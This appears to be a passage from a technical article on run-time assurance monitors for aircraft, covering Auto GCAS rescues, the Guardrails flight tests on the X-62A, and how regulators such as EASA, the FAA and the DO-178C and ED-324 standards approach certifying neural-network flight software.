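The best-known run-time assurance system is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with AFRL and NASA. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

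*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue by Auto GCAS. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft repeatedly called for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over during the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, a one-second delay would have taken the aircraft about 900 feet lower.

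A system that took the controls during a normal low pass would be dangerous, and pilots would turn it off. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system waits until an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. In the example dive, a monitor that acts at 290 metres doesn't affect a pilot who always pulls up at 350, but if it acted one second earlier, at 390 metres, it would interrupt that pilot every time. ASTM recommends setting the threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate, which the aircraft's specification should state.

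By the latest count, the ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave that figure when announcing that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force laboratory gave the same count three years earlier in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), so either no rescues have been confirmed since then or the figure is out of date.

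According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 percent of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these. The number of rescues can't confirm the 98 percent figure because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the system works more than 78 percent of the time. The rescues are still strong evidence that automatic recovery saves lives. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

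### Switching, filtering and blending

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the aircraft crosses the threshold, then takes over completely. This kind of switching is easy to analyse, but the change can be abrupt. If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the threshold, control may also alternate rapidly between the two controllers. A latched system avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the aircraft meets a stricter condition.

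A filter changes the untrusted command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter enforces the rule

ḣ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant, so the aircraft may approach the edge only at a rate that shrinks with the remaining margin. Suppose h is the height above a floor and α is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may descend at 50 metres per second when it is 500 metres above the floor, at 10 when it is 100 metres above, and at 1 when it is 10 metres above. It never goes through the floor, provided it can always slow its descent fast enough to obey the rule.

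Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the usual way to choose the command:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

Here u_des is the command the untrusted controller outputs, and u is the command the aircraft receives. To solve this, the filter must calculate how h changes with each part of the state, which takes a lot of computing when h comes from simulating a whole recovery. Blending avoids that calculation by mixing the untrusted command with the backup's.

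### Guardrails on the X-62A

Researchers tested a blending system called Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI agents had previously flown in dogfights. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test points over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. Guardrails can supervise an AI agent, but on these flights it supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits.

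The command to the aircraft was

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup

λ = e^(−β max(0, h))

where β sets how close to a limit the backup takes over. To find h, Guardrails simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state. It takes the smallest margin to any limit along the way, and also checks that the manoeuvre ends in a condition known to be safe. Far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the backup has control. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which leads away from a boundary without changing height.

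The simulation uses a simplified model of the aircraft with eight quantities: roll, pitch and heading angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. With the wings level, it reduces to

Ḣ = V sin θ

θ̇ = (g/V)(N − cos θ)

Ṅ = (u − N)/τ

H is altitude, V is airspeed, θ is the pitch angle and N is the load factor. N follows the command u with a lag of τ. The second equation describes the same curved path as the pull-up from the example dive. The model treats the aircraft as a point, sets its angle of attack to zero, and ignores wind and changes in airspeed.

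The tests became progressively harder:

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within limits, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control |
| A vertical boundary, or geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed there |
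| Geofence and altitude floor | Dived towards both at once | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and g-limits | Tried to break them repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | The geofence and floor held, with slight g overshoots |

The g overshoots happened because Guardrails limited only the commanded load, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the simple lag in the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the controls.

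The aircraft also bobbed gently while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. A simple example shows why a blend can act early. Suppose the pilot keeps commanding 0 g, the backup commands 2 g and β is 0.01 per metre. The aircraft can hold its height only when the blended command is 1 g, which requires λ to be 0.5 and happens about 70 metres above the floor. If β is ten times larger, the aircraft can get within about 7 metres of the floor, but control then passes to the backup over such a short distance that the blend is almost a switch. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more authority near the limits, but they chose to leave more of it with the pilot.

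These flights show that blending can work on a full-size fighter. Singletary and colleagues believe nobody had demonstrated this before with a control barrier function. But 14 successes in 14 tests are compatible with a success rate as low as 81 percent, even if the tests were independent. A learned controller may also change its commands much faster than a human pilot does. The altitude floor was an imaginary line more than three miles up, where a small breach would have been harmless. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails had no limit on angle of attack, so an aircraft could in principle stay within every programmed limit while slowing towards a stall. The researchers propose adding one.

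### The argument for trusting the monitor

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that a trusted monitor and backup make an untrusted controller acceptable. Suppose the aircraft is in the safe set now. The monitor predicts whether the untrusted controller's next command would keep it there. If so, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch uses the backup, which can keep the aircraft safe from its current state. Either way, the aircraft is in the safe set at the next step, and the same reasoning applies.

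The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works. Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification whenever they change the controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out in their 2021 tutorial. This let the X-62A team keep changing its software between flights. According to Castrejon, the aircraft's monitor confines experiments to a reduced flight envelope and gives control to a human pilot if the aircraft leaves that envelope.

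A backup that can only pull up or turn round is easier to trust because it does so little. But it can't complete a flight, so the aircraft can't use it all the time.

The argument is valid, but it relies on five premises:

1. The state estimate is right.
2. The model predicts the aircraft's motion correctly.
3. The backup is available whenever the monitor needs it.
4. The monitor doesn't fail for the same reason as the untrusted controller.
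5. If there are several monitors, they don't require incompatible actions.

### Wrong estimates and wrong models

If the monitor in the example calculates a dive angle of 30 degrees but the true angle is 35, the aircraft needs about 360 metres to recover instead of 280. Much larger errors are possible. Watchkeeper WK042's protective manoeuvres failed because they relied on the same false airspeed as the rest of the software, and the frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 made a protection system put the aircraft into a dive.

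ASTM's approach is to check the data first. A range check wouldn't detect a vane stuck at 4.5 degrees, because that is a normal reading, but comparing it with the pitch and flight-path angles could. The monitor can also allow for every state that fits the evidence, as one of the TaxiNet monitors does. If the dive angle is uncertain by 5 degrees, the monitor should act at 360 metres. This protects the aircraft but interrupts the pilot who would have pulled up at 350 metres, so better sensors would reduce false alarms as well as crashes.

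Errors in the model have similar effects. If damage or extra weight limits the pull-up to 3 g, the aircraft needs about 370 metres. A miscalculated weight or centre of gravity, like the one behind the YFQ-42A crash, could cause errors in a monitor that used the same figures. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. Their remedy is to calculate the safe set for a range of possible behaviour instead of a single prediction. This works if the range includes the aircraft's actual behaviour, but widening the range shrinks the safe set.

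### A backup that isn't available

On Watchkeeper WK043, the monitor switched to a backup computer that was running but still in ground mode. ASTM requires the backup's output to be available when the monitor selects it, and recommends that the backup send a signal when it can't provide output. A regular test should therefore check whether the backup is producing sensible flight commands.

A working backup may still be unsuitable for the situation. The Guardrails turn, for example, assumes that the aircraft isn't upside down. ASTM limits the system to conditions that both a monitor and a backup cover:

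D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_RF is the set of conditions in which at least one backup works, and D_M is the set in which at least one monitor works. The standard offers no protection outside the overlap of the two sets, so the aircraft shouldn't fly there under the untrusted controller. Landing needs particular care because a ground collision monitor has to let the aircraft reach the runway, so the monitor depends on the controller's estimate of the phase of flight, which can be wrong.

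The standard also allows a person to be the backup. One of its examples, from an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that learns in flight, backed up first by an automatic system and then by the pilot. A pilot can handle situations the designers didn't anticipate, but may need far longer than one second to respond. On Air France 447, the automation handed control to a crew who never understood what had failed.

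### Shared causes of failure

As with duplicated sensors, a single fault can affect both the untrusted controller and the monitor. If both rely on the same wrong airspeed reading, the monitor may miss a dangerous command that the error causes.

Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the monitor its own computer, power supply and sensors. The untrusted controller's output can also corrupt the monitor. A draft of the 2021 standard sent that output straight to the monitor, and Nagarajan and colleagues report that the working group was debating whether to change this. The published version sends the output through the input checks first.

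Keeping the monitor independent of the untrusted controller is harder when that controller is a learned policy. A human pilot rarely flies at the edge of the safe set, but a policy that scores higher there may do so on every flight. A small error in the monitor that a pilot might never encounter could then cause problems repeatedly.

A second monitor can look for different signs of trouble. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) describes using two monitors for a neural network that controls a spacecraft's attitude. An AI "watchdog" examines activity inside the network to predict when the network's performance will degrade, while a separate run-time assurance system enforces the safety limits. The watchdog can give an earlier warning, but it is another AI component that can be wrong,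 so it makes sense that the hard limits don't depend on it.

### Monitors that require different actions

Two monitors can require incompatible actions even when both are working correctly. If an aircraft is descending towards a hill with another aircraft just above it, the ground monitor may command a climb that the traffic monitor forbids. The aircraft may be inside both monitors' safe sets, because one manoeuvre would avoid the hill and another would avoid the traffic, yet have no manoeuvre that avoids both.

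Guardrails handles several limits at once by testing one backup manoeuvre against all of them and using the smallest margin. The 2024 flights showed that this works for a geofence, a floor and a g-limit together. But the method does not specify what to do when no available manoeuvre satisfies every limit. In the example dive, an aircraft at 250 metres can clear the ground with a 5 g pull-up but not with 4 g. If the g-limit is 4 g, the aircraft must exceed it or crash, and a brief 5 g is clearly better.

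ASTM requires an "Arbitrator" to settle conflicting recommendations and suggests choosing the backup with the lowest-risk outcome, but it doesn't specify how to calculate that risk. Nagarajan and colleagues list arbitration among the problems that need more research, and Kerianne Hobbs, who led the 2021 tutorial, told Castrejon that combining several safety systems was "one of the biggest challenges". Engineers can settle many conflicts in advance by ranking the limits, but conflicts between equally serious dangers, such as the hill and the other aircraft, need a manoeuvre designed to avoid both.

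### How good does the untrusted controller have to be?

ASTM and the 2021 tutorial warn against using run-time assurance to make up for a bad controller, because the risk depends on how often the aircraft needs rescuing. If the monitor and backup fail one time in 10,000 when needed, a controller that needs rescuing on one flight in 1,000 would crash about once in 10 million flights, while one that needs rescuing on every flight would crash about once in 10,000 flights. A controller that the backup keeps interrupting is also unlikely to finish its mission.

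Run-time assurance works best for dangers with a measurable limit and a known recovery, such as flying into the ground or leaving an assigned area. Some bad decisions create dangers with neither. If the cargo aeroplane has an oil leak and its controller chooses the more distant airfield, the aircraft may stay within every speed, height and attitude limit until the engine fails, when the nearer airfield may be out of reach. To catch that mistake, a monitor would have to assess the fault and compare the two airfields itself, which would make it much harder to verify than one that only checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

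## How much evidence certification demands

Before an airliner can carry passengers, a regulator must judge whether the evidence for its safety is sufficient. The standard for the worst failures is so strict that no practical amount of testing could show that an aircraft meets it, so regulators rely heavily on how engineers wrote and checked the software. This approach suits code written by people, but much of it doesn't work for a trained neural network, and regulators are still deciding what should replace those parts.

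### One failure in a billion hours

A catastrophic failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people. Regulators expect each kind of catastrophic failure on an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The number goes back to old accident records, in which serious accidents happened about once in a million hours and the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically. Each could therefore have a rate of

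10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Suppose engineers try to demonstrate this by flying. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper limit on λ is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

Lowering the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years to accumulate them, and a significant software change during that time would restart the count.

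Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that using two separately written programs would not reduce the testing needed, because showing that the programs fail independently would take as much testing as the original problem. If the failures were independent, and each program failed in one hour out of 32,000, both would fail together in about one hour out of a billion, and testing each program would take only about 95,000 hours. But separately written programs might not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written separately to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

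Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked a related question the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. How much should a successful test change an engineer's mind? If the engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has a 50 percent chance of running another 10,000 hours without one. Its chance of running without failure for the 100 million hours that a large fleet might fly is 1 in 10,000. An engineer who is confident in the software after such a test must have been nearly as confident before it.

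Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight 100 times faster than real time, could produce the 3 billion hours in about four months. But if the simulator omitted a hazard that destroys a real aircraft once every 10 million flight hours, it could show no failures even though the real failure rate was 100 times the target.

### How conventional software gets approved

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a circuit board fails, then combine the rates. Software fails because of design errors rather than wear, and nobody knows how to measure the rate of undiscovered errors. So regulators ask for evidence about the development process instead.

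*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces the chain of rules for large aeroplanes. The European safety rule, CS 25.1309, leads to a safety assessment of each aircraft function. The severity of a failure then largely determines the function's design assurance level, which sets how much work its developers must do under DO-178C, the standard for aviation software:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per hour | DO-178C objectives | Code the tests must exercise |
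|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | None | 0 | No requirement |

The rates apply to the failure as a whole. DO-178C explicitly doesn't assign a failure rate to the software, so even software that meets all 71 objectives has no calculated rate.

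Traceability is central to the standard. As *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. This exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Developers then write tests from the requirements and check which code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't cover.

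Suppose the code that detects touchdown contains the line "if low and jolt, then landed". A test in which both conditions are true runs the whole statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the decision comes out false. At level A, developers must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: both true, only "low" true, and only "jolt" true. With ten conditions joined by "and", they need 11 tests instead of all 1,024 combinations.

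These checks can't reveal that a requirement is itself wrong, as Watchkeeper's touchdown test was.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The first difficulty in certifying a neural network is writing its requirements. Engineers train a network to recognise runway signs because nobody can write a rule for identifying a sign from its pixels that is as explicit as "open the window when both lasers read less than 1 metre". The training images therefore define much of what the network should do.

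Learned controllers also lack traceability. The racing drone Swift's policy has about 21,000 parameters, and training adjusts them together, so no engineer can identify the ones that implement a particular requirement. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, considered treating a model's parameters as a data file, which DO-178C allows for things like configuration tables. This wouldn't solve the problem, because the developers would still have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.

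Test coverage is easy to achieve but almost worthless. Take the two-node network from the discussion of proofs:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

A program would compute this with a short loop that runs once for each node and checks whether the node's input is positive. If x is 0.5, the check is true for the first node and false for the second. This one test therefore runs every statement and takes every decision both ways, which is enough coverage even for level A. Suppose training produced a wrong sign, so the network adds the second term instead of subtracting it. At x = 0.5 the output is still 0.5, so the test passes, but at x = 2 the output is 3 instead of 1.

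Human review doesn't work either, because a reviewer can't tell from a list of weights whether it is accurate or consistent. The network also has to run on a flight computer different from the one used to train it, and tiny rounding differences sometimes changed who won a simulated dogfight.

Dmitriev and colleagues found that a trained network can satisfy DO-178C at level D. They treated the network as a set of detailed, low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for these, so developers only need to test the network against ordinary written requirements for the whole function. The network remains opaque, but developers don't have to examine its internal workings at level D because a failure would have only minor effects.

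### Learning assurance

To go further, EASA has proposed learning assurance. This is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it hasn't seen. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe its main parts. For a network that finds a runway in camera images, the work would go roughly like this:

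1. Declare the conditions in which the network will operate, such as daylight, certain weather and a list of runways.
2. Collect images that cover those conditions, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
3. Train the network and record how, so that engineers can trace any version back to its data.
4. Measure its errors on the test images and calculate a limit on how often it will be wrong in service.
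5. Convert the network for the flight computer and show that the conversion hasn't made it worse.
6. Record its inputs and outputs in service, to detect problems and help investigators.

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

The fourth step runs into the testing problem again. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigned a runway detector to level C, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. By the 3/T rule, showing this takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Engineers can't count 1,000 video frames from one approach as 1,000 tests, because successive frames look almost the same. Training the detector on every runway it would meet in service reduced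 one source of surprises. The same method can't cover glare, rain and dirt on the lens, because nobody can list every combination of them as they can list runways.

Thirty thousand approaches would be expensive but possible. A target failure rate of one in a billion would require 3 billion approaches. EASA's guidance initially excludes learned components at design assurance levels A and B, and accepts only networks trained on labelled examples before deployment.

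### Getting a sign reader to level C

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) worked through a level C case for a network that reads airport signs from a camera on the aircraft. They had already worked through level D for a version that only informs the pilot. The level C version could sound a warning or apply the brakes if the aircraft was about to pass a holding sign without permission.

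They used two networks and a monitor. The first network had 19 layers and ran in MATLAB, and the second had 50 layers and was written in Python. Different people built them, and each learned from images drawn by a different flight simulator. Each network reports the type of sign and draws a box around it. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both agree on the type and their boxes overlap enough:

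overlap = area in both boxes / area in either box

The team set the minimum overlap at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95 percent of the time. This threshold is quite loose. The monitor accepts two boxes of the same size even when one is shifted sideways by half its width, because their overlap is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

The team also found a partial substitute for traceability. Their written requirements listed three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged each image with the conditions it showed, so software could link requirements and images in both directions. This can reveal gaps, such as having no pictures of Boston in fog at dusk. But the conditions can be combined in 1,296 ways, so an image set could include every listed condition and still miss most of the combinations.

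The argument that two level D networks can form a level C system depends on the networks making different mistakes. Their different designs and data make this more plausible, but Knight and Leveson's experimental result is a reason to measure it. Both sets of images were also synthetic, so both networks could misread something that neither simulator draws realistically. EASA might not accept the argument anyway. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its approach does not reduce a learned component's assurance level just because the component is part of a larger system.

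The design also relies on a missing output being fairly safe. When the networks disagree, the monitor blocks the output and the pilot taxis without help. Dmitriev and colleagues left for later a third version, which would cover autonomous taxiing at level A or B. In that version, something else would still have to stop or steer an aircraft that lost its sign reader.

### Europe's proposed rules

EASA can approve a particular product without permanent AI rules by writing a special condition, a set of extra requirements for a feature that the existing rules don't cover. It issued *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) for this purpose. With permanent rules, each applicant wouldn't have to negotiate its own special condition.

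EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026. EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

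These standards are general, so a second proposal has to fit them into the rules for particular areas, such as aircraft design, drones and flight operations. EASA had planned to issue it in 2026, as Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, but had not done so by September.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their decisions. Applied strictly, that standard would exclude most large neural networks. EASA asks for explanations suited to the user, and for extra safety measures where those explanations are inadequate.

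The concept paper with EASA's detailed guidance has a broader scope but less force. The draft of Issue 03, on which EASA took comments until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit symbols and rules, and Level 3 automation.

Reinforcement learning needs its own guidance because the fourth step above assumes that each test has a right answer. That works for checking whether a picture contains a runway, but for a drone between two gates, several throttle settings might be equally good, and the effect of each depends on what the policy does next. The policy's actions also determine which situations it meets. After retraining, it may fly into states that the old test data never covered, so engineers can't simply reuse that data.

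### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started from individual products. Its July 2024 roadmap is still labelled Version I, and no 2026 edition appears to exist. The roadmap sets out principles, such as starting with less critical uses and approving frozen networks before ones that keep learning, but gives no timetable. EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050 in its roadmap, according to Weitering (2024) in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*.

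When a product raises a question that the rules don't answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this route for a small network that recommends a cruising height to the pilot. The company chose a level D function, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out what evidence it would accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues treat this as a sign that existing processes can handle learned software, though one of the three, Cofer, works for Collins. The example shows that a regulator and a company can agree on the evidence, but the conventional standard was already achievable at level D.

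The FAA has also funded research on more critical functions. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, built a safety argument for a hypothetical network that helps an aircraft line up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. They replaced the long list of DO-178C objectives with three "overarching properties":

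- Intent: the written description of what the system should do is right.
- Correctness: the system does what the description requires, in all foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything else the system does is harmless.

Watchkeeper's touchdown logic would have failed on intent. Innocuity is probably the hardest to show for a network, because nobody can list everything else it might do. Paul and colleagues assumed level A to make the exercise demanding, and acknowledge that the method needs more work. Another FAA-funded report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), concluded that assurance and certification still need significant advances before such systems can be integrated safely.

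### ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators in the United States and Europe both accept DO-178C. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and that the committee was then aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

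The first edition will cover only frozen networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C. A flight-critical controller trained by reinforcement learning would fall outside it because of both its criticality and its training method. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second edition, and its analysis of what is missing isn't due until June 2027.

Neither regulator will have to adopt the standard once it is published. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about the timing, while the FAA objected that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the network itself, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. An applicant who satisfies one regulator might still have to produce different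 evidence for the other.

### What regulators have approved

No approved civil aircraft appears to have a learned component in a flight-critical role. The closest public example is a system on an Embraer airliner that warns the pilots during landing if it predicts that the aircraft will run off the end of the runway. ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, announced a special condition for it in December 2025. The system uses small neural networks with fixed weights, which run quickly and need little memory, and it can't move the controls.

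EASA approved Embraer's runway warning system for the E2 family in July 2026, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). This is apparently the same system. If it misses a danger, the pilots are roughly as well off as they would be without it, though they may have come to rely on it. A false alert could make them abandon a good landing, which uses extra fuel but is usually safe.

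The Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a network that spots other aircraft for the pilot of a light aeroplane, as Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. There appears to be no public confirmation that it received approval, and the system would only have advised the pilot. *DEM* (2024), which proposes a way to flag a network's less trustworthy outputs, noted that published certification attempts had reached levels D and C, but none had reached A.

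### How the military can change software overnight

AI agents have nevertheless flown F-16s, because the US armed forces approve their own aircraft. They can clear one aircraft with one software version, restrict where and how it flies, and have an official accept the remaining risk. They can therefore require much less evidence about the software, as long as a crash would harm few people.

Suppose an experimental uncrewed jet crashes on one flight in 100, but flies over land so empty that only one crash in 100,000 would hit anybody. The chance of hitting someone is then one in 10 million per flight. Showing that the crash rate is below one in 100 takes about 300 flights without a crash, whereas showing that it is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million.

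The X-62A team could change its flight-critical code overnight because a safety pilot and a separate monitor protected the aircraft. Engineers could hardly do that on an airliner, where they would have to trace each change, work out which other functions it could affect, and repeat the relevant reviews and tests.

The military approach finds faults quickly, but its evidence is hard to reuse. Flights with an old version count as evidence for a new one only if the change didn't affect what those flights tested. The safety argument also weakens when the aircraft leaves the test range, because it relied partly on the land below being empty. The YFQ-42A flew again within seven weeks of its crash. An airliner with the same history would need a much stronger explanation of why the fault couldn't return.

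### Can process evidence support the target?

Defenders of conventional certification point to its record. A joint report by EASA and the FAA states that the current standards have met the safety needs of aircraft systems. Airliners have depended on flight-control software since the 1980s, and it has rarely caused a fatal crash.

The record is good, but it can't confirm a rate of one in a billion. When the Australian investigators reported on Qantas 72, the A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours. Even if software had caused no catastrophic failure in all that time, the upper limit would be

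3 / 28,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

which is about 100 times the target. No study has established that level A software fails less often than one in a billion, or that it fails less often than level B software by any particular factor.

The computer scientist John Rushby has offered a better defence. He argues that careful development might show that software probably contains no serious fault, even though it can't show that the software has a tiny failure rate. At the target rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours has about a 10 percent chance of suffering a given catastrophic failure. An engineer who is 90 percent sure that the software has no such fault can therefore claim roughly the same protection without measuring a failure rate.

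Process evidence could plausibly justify 90 percent confidence in well-understood code, but the confidence also has to cover the requirements and the safety assessment. More thorough testing of the MCAS code, for example, wouldn't have corrected Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope with a false activation.

Rushby's argument doesn't apply well to a network that interprets images. Its developers know it will sometimes be wrong, so they can't claim it is probably free of faults and must measure its error rate instead. Some people in the industry see no need to treat neural networks differently. One, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would verify each feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety". That is reasonable at level D, where engineers can test the behaviour thoroughly. Regulators turned to process evidence because such thorough testing isn't possible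 at level A. A small network with physical inputs has better prospects of certification, because a formal proof can rule out particular faults.

Pairing an image network with a simpler run-time monitor reduces the evidence the network itself needs. If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 100,000, a dangerous error goes uncaught once in a billion hours, provided that the two fail independently. About 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous error could support the network's rate. Testing the monitor to its rate would take 300,000 realistic errors, all of them caught, so in practice engineers would have to rely on proofs and on the same kind of process evidence that supports conventional software today.
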